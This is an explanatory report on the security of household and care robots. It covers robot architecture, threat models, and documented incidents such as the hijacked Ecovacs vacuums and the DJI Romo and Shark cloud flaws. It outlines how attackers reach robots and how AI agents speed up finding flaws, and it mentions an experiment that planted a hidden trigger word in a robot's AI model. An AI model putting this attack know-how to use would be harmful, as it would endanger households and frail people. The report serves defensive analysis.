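# Security risks of household robots and the people they care for

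## What is a household robot made of, and what does it mean for one to be compromised?

A household robot is a machine sold for home use that senses its surroundings and moves itself or its parts. The most common kind vacuums floors. Others mow lawns, clean pools and windows, keep people company, or carry a camera and screen from room to room so that a relative elsewhere can look in (telepresence). A care robot is a household robot that helps look after a person, for example by reminding, monitoring, fetching or lifting. Since October 2025, buyers have also been able to order a humanoid, a robot with a head, two arms and two legs, for general housework.

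A robot is compromised when someone controls or alters its data, instructions or movements without the right to do so. This deliberately broad definition covers a stranger who only watches through a vacuum cleaner's camera, as well as someone who steers a humanoid's arms or changes the time of a medicine reminder.

### The robots in homes in late 2026

Cleaning machines make up most of the market. Shipments of home cleaning robots reached 32.72 million in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, according to the research firm IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026). Vacuums have the largest share, and mowers and window cleaners are driving the growth. Shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 11.205 million, up 21.5% on a year earlier, according to a Chinese newspaper brief on IDC's data, 每日经济新闻's *机构：二季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026). Vacuums accounted for 7.885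 million of those, a figure the vacuum maker Roborock (2026) also cites.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports a similar total for consumer robots of every kind, with almost 34.2 million sold in 2025, up 37% from 2024 (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). The IFR surveyed a sample of 238 suppliers for this edition, did not scale their answers up to the whole industry, and advises against comparing figures from different editions. That advice is sound, because a 37% rise to 34.2 million implies about 25 million robots sold in 2024, but the previous edition, *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), gave 20.1 million for that year.

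These counts include few care robots. Domestic tasks made up 97% of the consumer robots in the 2025 edition, and IFR recorded just 536 sales of robots for care at home. The true number is probably higher, since machines sold as companions or general helpers can also remind and monitor people. The research literature describes a much wider range of care robots. *Comprehensive Guide to Home Robot Security* (Hashemi and Hung, 2025) lists robots that detect falls, give medicine reminders, help with dressing, steady a person who is walking and move a person from one place to another. Few of these have become mass products. The market for lifelike companion robots is also small. Realbotix, which makes silicone-skinned ones, plans a first run of 250 for late 2027.

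Most of the household robots that a stranger could reach in large numbers today are low, light machines with wheels. The robots that could do the most physical harm, or that frail people depend on most, are still few.

### What the first home humanoids can do alone

Humanoid sales are small but rising fast. IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025 for commercial and professional work. The consultancy Omdia counted 13,000 humanoids deployed worldwide that year, according to an AFP report carried by Japan Today; IFR's height limit may explain some of the gap. The firm Smart Analytics Global credits the Chinese maker AgiBot with about 8,400 units and 44% of the market in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Those figures imply roughly 19,000 units from all makers. None of these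 totals separates homes from factories, laboratories and shops.

The same state-run newspaper reports that another Chinese company, PrimeBOT, claims to have built 10,000 "personal robots" and to have begun delivering them to buyers in seven cities on 1 October 2026. Prices start at 19,999 yuan, about $3,000. If the claim is true and most buyers are households, thousands of these robots are already reaching homes. However, industry observers cited in the newspaper also name shops and schools as destinations.

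Journalists have described NEO, a home humanoid from the American company 1X, in far more detail. It stands 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that 1X's Californian factory is already building robots and that buyers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest. It also reports that the first robots will manage only basic tasks alone, with cooking blocked entirely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can open a door by itself but probably can't do a job that takes more than 30 seconds.

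When the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO in October 2025, the robot completed no tasks on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. Even so, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. That test is now a year old, and 1X has since shown hands with touch sensors and force control. But in July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) still judged that the hardware needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

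1X sells its robot with teleoperation, meaning that a person in a headset can drive it from a distance. The company markets this as Expert Mode. The owner books a session for a task the robot has not learned, then admits the operator, a 1X employee in the United States, by voice or by phone. 1X wants these sessions largely because they supply training data. The operator sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and hears through its microphones. Rings of light in place of the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms as off limits, but smartmania.cz points out that blurring faces does not hide letters on the table. Owners can also drive the robot themselves from anywhere in the world, using the app and a headset.

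The security concern is that the robot is designed to let someone with a headset control its arms from a distance. Booking, consent and the coloured lights restrict who uses this connection and let the household see when somebody does. Their effectiveness depends on whether an intruder could get around them. If the same software admits the operator and switches the lights, one break-in might defeat both safeguards.

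### The path of one command

Suppose a woman who has trouble walking asks her robot to bring her the glass from the kitchen table. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies on humanoid security, divides such a robot into seven layers. From bottom to top, they are the motors and frame, sensing, real-time data processing, middleware (the software that passes messages between the robot's parts), decision-making, the application for the task, and the social interface, through which people and the robot interact. Her request enters at the top layer and ends as electric current in a motor. Designs differ, and a robot vacuum cleaner needs only some of these steps, but the route is roughly as follows.

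A command to the robot starts at a microphone or a phone. If someone speaks, software turns the sound into text, and unless the robot can tell voices apart, its designers have trusted everyone within earshot. If someone uses the app, the designers have trusted whoever holds the unlocked phone or has the password. In both cases, the system needs to check who is asking (authentication) and what that person is allowed to do (authorisation). A visiting nurse, for instance, might be allowed to call the robot over but not to look through its recordings. The two checks are easy to confuse. For example, a server can correctly establish that a request comes from a real customer and still fail to check whether the robot belongs to that customer.

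The request then often travels over the home network or a mobile connection to the cloud back end, which consists of the maker's servers. Robots use these servers to receive commands, store data and often run their AI. Hashemi and Hung favour this arrangement because a home robot has little computing power and a limited battery. From here on the woman also trusts the maker, its staff and probably a company that rents out the servers, as do a great many strangers. Robots from one maker that depend on the same servers, keys or software form a fleet. The back end can be a single point of failure for the fleet, meaning that if it fails, the whole fleet fails.

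Next, an AI model has to interpret the command and work out how to carry it out. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can handle the words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. On NEO, a model called Redwood controls the walking and the arms together. The household trusts whoever trained the model, and sometimes another company too. Realbotix robots, for example, can connect to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The household also trusts whatever is in front of the camera, because the model uses the picture to find the glass, and a misleading picture can change the movement even when nobody has altered the command. In a teleoperated session, a human operator replaces the model, and the household trusts that person instead.

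The resulting plan goes to the onboard computer, unless the model is already running there. Humanoids commonly use the Linux operating system and the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is middleware despite its name. The household trusts every program on this computer and everyone who can install a new one, including whoever controls the maker's software updates. An intruder with root access, which is full control of the operating system, can generally read the cameras, replace the plan and edit the record of what happened, which is why so much of robot security depends on this computer.

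The next components are the motor controllers, small circuits that compare a joint's actual position with its planned position many times a second and adjust the current to reduce the difference. They typically accept every command from the onboard computer. A controller that receives a target angle for the elbow cannot check whether it came from the woman's request or a stranger's.

The last parts are the safety functions, which are meant to prevent injury, such as an emergency stop or a limit on force or speed. Some robots also run a safety filter, which checks planned movements earlier in the path. The household trusts the designers to have kept these protections separate from everything above them. If the force limit is a number stored on the onboard computer, root access may be enough to change it. A mechanical limit is harder to remove by sending a message. SlashGear, for example, describes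 NEO's synthetic tendons as limiting how much force the robot can exert by accident.

The robot sends pictures, its battery level and notices of completed tasks back up the same path. A daughter who checks the app from work sees only this information, so an intruder who controls the path can show her a calm kitchen whatever is happening there.

In the studies that Surve and colleagues reviewed, security problems are concentrated at the boundaries between layers, because one layer acts on input from another, often without checking where it came from. They propose checking at every boundary whether the sender is authorized, whether the message's contents are allowed and whether the requested movement is within safe limits.

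A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something they aren't authorized to do, and an attack is an attempt to use one. The attack surface is all the places where an outsider can send input to the robot; NEO's includes cameras, microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. Remote takeover means gaining control of a robot without touching it, over the internet, a local network or short-range radio. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what access they have, what they want and what they could damage. It makes little sense to call a robot secure without one, because a robot that would keep out a distant criminal may still let in a former partner who has the password.

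### Three kinds of loss

Security engineers sort the damage into loss of confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) and availability (working when needed). The following examples are invented, but each uses a function that care robots already have or that researchers have proposed for them.

Confidentiality is breached when a stranger obtains video of a man being helped to wash, or learns from the robot's map and schedule that he is alone every afternoon. The robot can keep behaving normally, so the family may never find out.

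A loss of correctness means that somebody has altered data or commands. For example, the robot might announce the evening tablets at noon, or its fall detector might report no fall while a woman lies on the bathroom floor. This is the worst kind of loss in care because the robot keeps running, so people continue to rely on it.

Availability is the simplest of the three. An attacker who takes the maker's servers offline can stop a robot from fetching a drink or calling for help. If the robot is a vacuum cleaner, its owner is left with a dusty floor, but someone who needs a robot to get out of bed may be stuck there until another person comes.

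Protecting against one loss can cause another. Unplugging a robot that may be spying stops any spying at once, but it also turns off the fall alarm. A household that depends on the robot may reasonably hesitate to unplug it, while the owner of a hacked doorbell would not.

### Safety and security

Safety is protection against accidents, while security is protection against people who mean harm. A safety engineer estimates how often a sensor will break or a child will step into the robot's way, and adds a second protection in case the first one fails. That works well when failures are rare and independent. But an attacker can choose a failure and cause it deliberately, even if it would happen by accident only one time in a million, and can wait to do so until the person is on the stairs. If the protections share a weakness, the attacker can cause several failures at once.

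Security and safety overlap in a machine that moves, because an intruder who alters the robot's instructions could change where a 30 kg body goes and how hard its hand closes. Hashemi and Hung write that home robots have more advanced actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) than other smart-home equipment, which makes the threats to safety more serious. Surve and colleagues likewise warn that breaches of humanoids can have direct and immediate physical consequences.

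A security flaw is also a safety flaw when it affects the robot's movements, the data they depend on, or a service that keeps a person from harm, but not when it only leaks old cleaning maps. How much harm it can do then depends on the robot's body: a vacuum cleaner can trip someone, a mower has blades, and NEO can lift as much as 70 kg, according to SlashGear.

Safety and security can also conflict, which Hashemi and Hung count among the distinguishing features of home robots. For safety, anyone in the room, including a child or a frightened visitor, should be able to press the emergency stop without a password. But if the stop also works over the internet without a password, any stranger can freeze the robot while it is helping someone out of a chair.

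## Who might attack a home robot, and what have attackers done so far?

In October 2008, computer scientists at the University of Washington bought three household robots and tried to break into them. Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009) argued in *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* that it was a good time to look for flaws, because the field was young and badly flawed robots had not yet spread everywhere.

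Two of the three robots were cameras on wheels. The $350 Rovio was for adults who wanted to watch their home or look in on relatives. The $300 Spykee did much the same but was a toy for children. The third, the RoboSapien V2, was a toy humanoid that cost about $250 and could walk and grip objects. Its owner controlled it with an infrared remote, and it could not send pictures.

### What the 2009 tests found and predicted

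The Rovio came without a password. Even after the owner set one, anyone who could reach the robot over the network could watch its video without the password. The Spykee protected its remote sessions better, but the researchers put a computer between the robot and a distant user and collected enough information to log in later. The Spykee chimed when somebody logged in, but an intruder could immediately turn the speaker down. NEO's coloured lights might fail as a warning in the same way.

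The researchers acknowledged that a well-secured home network would have stopped most of these attacks. They didn't want to rely on one, because many households set up their networks badly and a neighbour has plenty of time to keep trying.

The RoboSapien seemed harmless by itself. It could pick up keys, but it couldn't open a door or light a match. The researchers then used it with a compromised Rovio. They remotely steered the RoboSapien to lift keys from a low surface and hold them in front of the Rovio's camera, and got a picture clear enough for copying a key, though they did not cut one. A maker could have carefully examined either robot on its own and still missed this risk.

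Denning and colleagues also expected that an intruder might take embarrassing photographs, upset a child by speaking through the robot, or chase the family dog while the owner was out. All of these have since happened in some form. In 2024 strangers drove a robot vacuum after a dog in Los Angeles and shouted abuse at people through other vacuums. Intimate pictures taken by test vacuums also reached social media, although insiders leaked those. Denning and colleagues predicted worse attacks too, such as tripping an unsteady older person, playing voices to confuse someone with dementia, or unlocking a door for a burglar. None of the cases described below went that far. The researchers expected far more capable home robots within five to ten years, which was too early for robots with useful arms.

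Their paper ends with questions for designers. Nine concern the robot and its surroundings, such as what it can sense, how strong it is and who else will be in the room. Mobility is also on the list, because a moving robot can bring together things that people keep apart, such as fireplace embers and curtains. Five more questions concern harm to privacy, property, bodies and minds, and harm that is possible only when the robot is combined with other devices. The researchers count it as bodily harm when a robot fails to do something essential, such as handing out medicine or moving a person who can't move alone.

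These questions are still useful because they depend on what a robot can do rather than on any particular model. They are less useful for identifying who would attack. The attackers in the paper are mostly outsiders, such as a stranger driving past, a neighbour, a thief or "the mean kid down the block".

### A threat model for the home

The table adds people who already have some access. In the last column, "not searched" leaves open whether a case exists.

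| Attacker | Access | Aim | Likely victim | Best real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | A reused password or a known flaw | Amusement, shock, harassment | Whoever is at home, including children and pets | Abuse of Ecovacs vacuums in the United States, May 2024 |
| Thief or extortionist | The same, sometimes bought from someone else | Learning when a home is empty, copying keys, demanding money | Absent owners; people who can't do without the robot | Not searched; Denning and colleagues photographed keys in a laboratory |
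| Abusive partner or relative | Their own account, a shared password, or a robot they set up | Watching, frightening or controlling someone | A partner, a former partner or an older relative | Not searched |
| Maker's employee, contractor or remote operator | Recordings or live controls that come with the job | Curiosity, gossip, money | Testers, customers and their visitors | Leak of Roomba test images from 2020; remote operators not searched |
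| State or supplier | A hidden way in, the update system, or pressure on the maker | Spying, or disrupting many homes at once | People of political interest, or an entire fleet | Attacks not searched; a public record lists a back door in a robot dog |
| AI agent acting for any of these | Whatever its user can reach | Its user's aim | The same people | Tests by researchers, and one accidental discovery |

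Most security advice is about the first two rows. Strong passwords and prompt updates help against strangers, but not against a man who set up his partner's robot and still has the account. His login is valid, so the maker's server accepts it. The problem is harder to solve when the robot is used for care, because a family may have good reasons for letting a son see his mother's kitchen from another city, and the software has no way to distinguish looking after her from controlling her. A useful protection would let her see who has access and remove it herself, if she is able to.

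The evidence for the row on states and suppliers consists of access and suspicion. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot-dog security, cites a 2025 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database for a back door (a hidden way into a system) in the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree. The back door's existence doesn't establish who put it there or whether anyone used it to spy.

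The US government was suspicious of the Chinese drone maker DJI long before the company began selling vacuums in autumn 2025. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, the US Army told its members to stop using DJI drones in 2017, and the Federal Communications Commission later banned imports of new models. DJI is challenging the ban in court. These measures concern what drones might reveal about sensitive government sites, so they are poor evidence about vacuums in homes. But they show that a government can regard a supplier as the attacker, in which case the supplier's updates no longer count as protection.

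### The Ecovacs attacks of May 2024

The clearest case of strangers abusing household robots in real homes comes from the United States. Intruders took over at least three Deebot X2 vacuums, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, within one week in May 2024, according to *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* in Tom's Guide. The total number of vacuums taken over is unclear. The Australian broadcaster ABC investigated the case, and other outlets relayed its findings.

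Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television with his family when his robot vacuum started making a noise like a broken-up radio signal, with snatches of a voice. He opened the Ecovacs app and saw that a stranger was interfering with the robot, Global News reports. Resetting it didn't help. The voice, which sounded to him like a teenager's, came back shouting racial slurs, so he turned the vacuum off, according to Digital Trends.

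In Los Angeles, an attacker used a Deebot robot vacuum to chase its owner's dog through the house. In El Paso, an attacker used another Deebot to shout slurs at its owner until someone unplugged it. Deccan Herald quotes one owner who worried that the camera might have filmed him or his children undressed.

How the intruders got in is still disputed. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which someone takes usernames and passwords leaked from one website and tries them on another. The company said its investigation had found no sign of a breach in its systems, and it traced the login attempts to a single internet address. ABC instead pointed to a security flaw in the X2. ABC reporter Julian Fell took control of an Ecovacs vacuum from his office, with the owner's permission and the help of security researcher Dennis Giese, according to TechRadar's *If you think your robot vacuum is watching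 you*.

Fell's test proved that Ecovacs robots had a serious flaw, but not that the intruders used it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack Giese and a colleague presented in 2024 worked over Bluetooth. Bluetooth has a short range, so somebody would have had to get near homes in three states within a week. Reused passwords therefore seem the more likely explanation, though the company had an obvious interest in that explanation. If it is correct, the break-ins needed very little skill, and a former partner who knew the password could have done the same.

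The Minnesota case caused real but limited harm. *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes it as actual harm in the form of verbal abuse, though an AI system wrote the entry's summary. The owners found out because the intruders wanted to be noticed. Someone with the same access who kept quiet and only used the camera might have watched them for months.

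### The leak of Roomba test images

In 2020, test versions of the Roomba J7 vacuum photographed people in their homes, including a young child and a woman on the toilet. The maker, iRobot, sent images to Scale AI, a company that hires workers to label pictures for training AI models. Workers in Venezuela then shared some of them in private groups on Facebook and the chat service Discord, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), which summarised an investigation by MIT Technology Review.

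MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the images and thought it unlikely that they were the only ones to leak. In its follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, stressed that the pictures came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer data was involved. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the photos.

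Nearly a dozen people who took part in iRobot's data collection disputed Angle's account of what they had agreed to. The agreements they showed the magazine allowed the company to use images for machine learning but contained no explicit statement that other people would look at the images. One tester received a $30 gift card for three months of daily recordings.

The pictures leaked without anyone breaking into a robot. The vacuums worked as iRobot intended, and the labellers had permission to see the pictures but not to publish them. A password or encryption between the robot and the server would not have prevented the leak. iRobot had promised testers that its suppliers would be under strict confidentiality, but that does little to prevent a screenshot. A tester called Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought that iRobot had explained the data collection responsibly, but he objected that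 its controls were loose enough for a contractor to export the images.

Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that campaigns against surveillance, pointed out that one person agrees to the terms on behalf of everyone in the home. This problem matters even more for care robots. A daughter might accept the terms for a robot that helps her father wash. He may have dementia and be unable to agree, and the visiting nurse may never be asked.

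Home humanoids give insiders more to misuse than the Roomba labellers had. The labellers worked with stored pictures, while a humanoid's remote operator sees the home live and controls the robot's arms.

### How much skill does an attack still need?

The researchers in 2009 had to know how to capture and reconstruct wireless traffic. AI models can now do much of this work, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can hack a consumer robot with the help of such models. Most of that team works at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company.

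Researchers tested a Hookii robot mower, a HOBOT window cleaner and a Hypershell exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. They gave an AI agent called CAI only each product's name. The agent looked for ways to connect to the robot, tested them for weaknesses and wrote programs to confirm what it found. Human operators guided it throughout and stepped in for safety when a test reached the makers' own servers.

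The study found 38 flaws, with 9 in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The researchers rated 30 of them high or critical. Login details shared by every Hookii mower could be used to reach 267 connected machines. Someone within about 70 metres of the window cleaner might be able to switch off its suction while it was on the glass. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone nearby and received its motor commands over the same link.

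There is little reason to doubt that most of these flaws exist, since the researchers confirmed them with working attacks. They disclose the exceptions, which include two exoskeleton flaws they found only by reading code and a data leak they saw once and couldn't reproduce.

The claim about skill is much weaker. The paper's summary says such work used to take months, but its main text estimates 33 hours for experts, against about 7 for CAI. The authors warn that their timings are not controlled measurements. They mention one comparison, in which an outside team examined the exoskeleton without CAI leading the work and got similar results in about five hours. More importantly, the people guiding CAI were professionals. The study suggests that AI makes experts several times faster, but it doesn't show what beginners could achieve. Testing that would require giving beginners the same robots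 and letting only half of them use the agent.

Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it develops CAI and makes the Robot Immune System, a defensive product of the type that the paper says must now be rebuilt around AI. The researchers chose not to apply for entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which makes their findings harder for outsiders to check. They did try to warn all three makers, and Hypershell replied that it wasn't accepting such reports.

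The flaws were basic, including missing passwords and unchanged default ones, and the researchers say that none of this required sophisticated methods. A moderately skilled person could probably have found many of them without AI. That makes the study a less impressive demonstration of what AI can do, but it is worrying for anyone who owns one of these robots.

A discovery in February 2026 is in some ways better evidence, because the person who made it wasn't looking for a security flaw. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he asked an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He found that he could reach about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Tech Times' *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller* (2026). He told DJI, and the article reports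 no major misuse. Azdoufal is an engineer, so he was no beginner either, but with the assistant's help he didn't have to learn how the connection worked.

AI models are also getting better at finding logic bugs, in which software does the wrong thing without crashing, such as a server letting one customer control another customer's robot. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known logic bugs when given only the code and no hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). This should help makers more than intruders, because makers have the code for their own servers and outsiders usually don't. But makers still have to run the search and fix what it finds. The same article describes a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software.

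### Injuries, and what silence in the record is worth

Known attacks on home robots have frightened and humiliated people and invaded their privacy. A news search for people injured by hacked home robots returns only tests and demonstrations by researchers. For example, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an experiment, in which nobody was injured, where computer scientists planted a hidden trigger in an AI model so that a secret code word could set off dangerous behaviour.

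Published totals can give a different impression. The security company VicOne said in July 2026 that it had tracked more than 20 public "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months involving robots and similar AI-driven machines. That total combines incidents that affected people with flaws that researchers found on their own equipment. The new database, which VicOne helped to build, counts flaws, not victims. Its compilers judged that 81 of the 255 robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but they stress that this is their own analysis and not a record of proven attacks. The database also covers drones and robots that no household would own.

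No injury has been confirmed, but how much that tells us about the danger depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Suppose that strangers secretly watched through 50 home robots last year, and that each intrusion had a 1% chance of reaching the news. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60%, so a lack of reports could not rule them out. If there were also 50 ransom demands, each with a 25% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of those would be less than one in a million. The numbers are invented and the calculation assumes the cases are independent, but the example shows why a careful search that found no extortion would be much stronger evidence that none had occurred than a search that found no spying.

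If an attacker makes a robot vacuum trip a grandmother, her family will notice the fall but will probably blame bad luck or a faulty sensor. In care, a missed tablet likewise looks like forgetfulness. Few people would think to have the robot's computer examined, and an intruder with root access may have altered its records.

Attackers have also had few opportunities to cause serious injury, since most home robots are still low machines on wheels. A clean record from those machines is weak evidence about the risk from strong humanoids working beside frail people, because hardly any humanoids have done so yet.

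The lack of reported attacks isn't evidence of hidden attacks either. Researchers have strong reasons to look for flaws, including rewards, reputation and products to sell, so a long list of flaws partly reflects how hard they look. Criminals may have easier ways of making money. After a researcher reported that one Shark vacuum could send commands to others, the company fixed the flaw in July 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence by early December that criminals had used it.

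In the Alias Robotics study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined the server that Hookii's mowers connect to and noticed that at least one outside computer had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They don't identify its owner, who could have been a contractor, another researcher or an intruder. The people whose lawns the mowers were mapping had no way of knowing it was there.

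## How can a stranger take control of a home robot?

A stranger can often control a robot remotely through its maker's cloud. The unidentified computer that collected data about Hookii's mowers used the same route, through their server. Otherwise, the stranger has to get within range of the robot's radio or onto the network it uses.

The table lists five cases, and no known report describes criminals exploiting any of them. UniPwn and UniBLEed are the names their discoverers gave to two sets of flaws in robots from Unitree, the Chinese company whose Go1 robot dog had a back door.

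| Case and date made public | Missing check | Machines within reach | Tested on | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuums, February 2026 | Authorisation | Nearly 7,000 | The finder's own vacuum and a journalist's | DJI says two updates in February 2026 closed it |
| Shark vacuums, July 2026 | Authorisation | About 674,000 answered a probe in one region | Vacuums the finder had bought | Closed in the cloud on 20 July 2026 |
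| Yarbo mowers, date not confirmed | Authentication | Reportedly every active mower; no count confirmed | Mowers in use, some of whose owners journalists visited | App flaws repaired; shared password still there at last report |
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Authentication | Four Unitree models; no count | Unitree robots, owners not named | Unitree announced an update; no fixed version confirmed |
| UniBLEed, August 2026 | Both | Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid; no count | Four robots, with spread tried on two | Cloud part closed in July 2026; firmware reportedly released, not independently checked |

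### Through the maker's cloud

A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the home. A robot vacuum gets around this by opening a connection to the maker's server and keeping it open. The router then lets in commands sent back over that connection.

On the server, a program called a message broker sorts the traffic into channels. A robot typically reports its map and battery level on one channel and receives commands on another, and the owner's app can use both. The broker has to authenticate each user or device that connects, then check which channels it may use. If the broker skips the second step, any customer can act as the owner of any robot.

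Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer who wanted to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller, connected to DJI's server with his own vacuum's token (a piece of data that serves as proof of identity). The server correctly accepted the token but did not limit which channels a customer could read, so he also had access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums, DroneXL (2026) reports. According to Popular Science, he could get live pictures, sound, maps and status data from them, and work out roughly where they were from their internet addresses.

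The server had identified Azdoufal correctly, so it is misleading to call this an authentication flaw, as some reports do, including one from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A stronger password would not have protected Romo owners, because Azdoufal never needed anyone else's password, though it would have helped against the reused logins that Ecovacs blamed for the 2024 attacks on its vacuums.

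Azdoufal could reach far more machines than he tested. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* puts the total at about 6,700 vacuums, while TechSpot gives more than 10,000 devices because it also counts other DJI products. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that he tried the camera and remote control with a friend, and IAPP reports that he watched a journalist's vacuum clean the living room.

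DJI told Popular Science that it had found the problem through an internal review in late January and had fixed it with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. PC Gamer reports that the fix came within days of Azdoufal and The Verge contacting the company. Both accounts could be true, but outsiders can't check when DJI's review began. A DJI spokesperson acknowledged a "backend permission validation issue" and described the access to live video as a "theoretical potential". That description understates the problem, because Azdoufal had watched a real living room, although its owner knew about the test.

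Azdoufal later collected a $30,000 reward, according to Tom's Hardware. The flaw that exposed thousands of homes appears to be fixed, but Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* says that other security gaps remained after the February updates.

### One vacuum's identity, used on others

In the Shark case, the broker gave too much access to a robot's identity rather than a customer's. Each connected Shark vacuum has a certificate, a digital identity document that it presents to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company that carries messages for the maker, SharkNinja. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 took one vacuum apart, extracted its certificate and used it to send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026). A region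 is a geographical cluster of Amazon's data centres, and a certificate from one doesn't work in another.

The effect was worse than what was reported in the DJI case, because software on the vacuums also ran commands from the cloud broker with root access, without checking that the commands came from SharkNinja. This let tokay0 do more than he could have done through the owner's app. Testing only vacuums he had bought, he took control of a second one, of a different model, and watched the live picture from its camera. Tom's Hardware reports that he could also get stored maps and Wi-Fi passwords.

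An attacker has to open up a vacuum, but it can be any Shark vacuum from the same region as the victim's, including one bought for the purpose. The owners of the other vacuums could do nothing to prevent this.

To estimate how many vacuums were exposed, tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours. He saw 1,517,605 different serial numbers, and 673,816 of those vacuums, or 44%, answered a probe. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that they gave the kind of answer linked to the command feature. These vacuums were probably vulnerable, but nobody broke into them. The count covers only one region, so it isn't a worldwide total.

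SharkNinja was slow to act. By tokay0's account, he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026 and the company acknowledged it on 12 March. On 27 April it told him it was reviewing the report, and on 3 July it promised to finish by 10 July, then missed the date. He also says the company played down the flaw's severity and questioned whether it deserved a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. He applied for one himself, according to CyberInsider (2026), and published on 13 July.

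SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, a date also given in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). The next day, the company told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability. The flaw had stayed open for 134 days after the private report and seven more after publication. Owners didn't have to install anything, because the company only had to change permissions in the cloud. Such a simple fix makes the delay harder to excuse. It also makes it look as if publication prompted the company to act, although SharkNinja may have been close to finishing anyway.

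### A password shared by every mower

Yarbo's robot mowers weigh more than 200 pounds (about 90 kg) and connect by Wi-Fi and 4G. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, the German security researcher Andreas Makris found that they all had the same root password. Owners couldn't change it permanently because each software update restored the original.

A password is meant to identify one person or a few trusted people. Because the same password opened every mower, using it showed only that someone had learned it, perhaps from a mower of their own. The password also gave root access, so no later check limited what that person could do. SlashGear reports that Makris gained control of every active Yarbo in the world and could find owners' email addresses, locations and Wi-Fi passwords.

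The Verge checked Makris's claims by visiting owners he had located. One was a retired Microsoft network architect who had put his mower on a separate guest network with its own filtering. That may have protected his other devices, but it didn't hide the mower's location, which a reporter followed to his door. Makris also found three Yarbos near a power plant, and one appeared to belong to a nuclear security analyst.

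These visits are good evidence that Makris could identify real owners through their machines, but weaker evidence of what he could make the mowers do. SlashGear reports that he had full control but doesn't describe a test in which he started the blades of a stranger's mower.

Yarbo first told Makris that the remote access was deliberate and let the company help customers with mechanical and software problems. That is plausible, since a technician who can log in to a broken mower may save its owner a long wait. But it doesn't explain why the same password had to work on every mower. Yarbo later fixed some flaws in its app. At the time of SlashGear's article, Yarbo hadn't fixed the firmware, the robot's built-in software, which contained the shared password.

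Ecovacs robots, like Yarbo's, had a shared secret of this kind. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists a key built into the machines among the flaws that could have let an attacker send them malicious updates.

### From within Bluetooth range

A new robot can't join the home Wi-Fi because it doesn't have the password. Many makers solve this with Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio that lets the owner's phone send the Wi-Fi details to the robot. The robot has to accept this first message before it has any network connection, and often before it has a registered owner, so it is hard to design a good check of who sent it. If the setup channel stays open afterwards, a neighbour or someone in the street can also try to send the robot messages.

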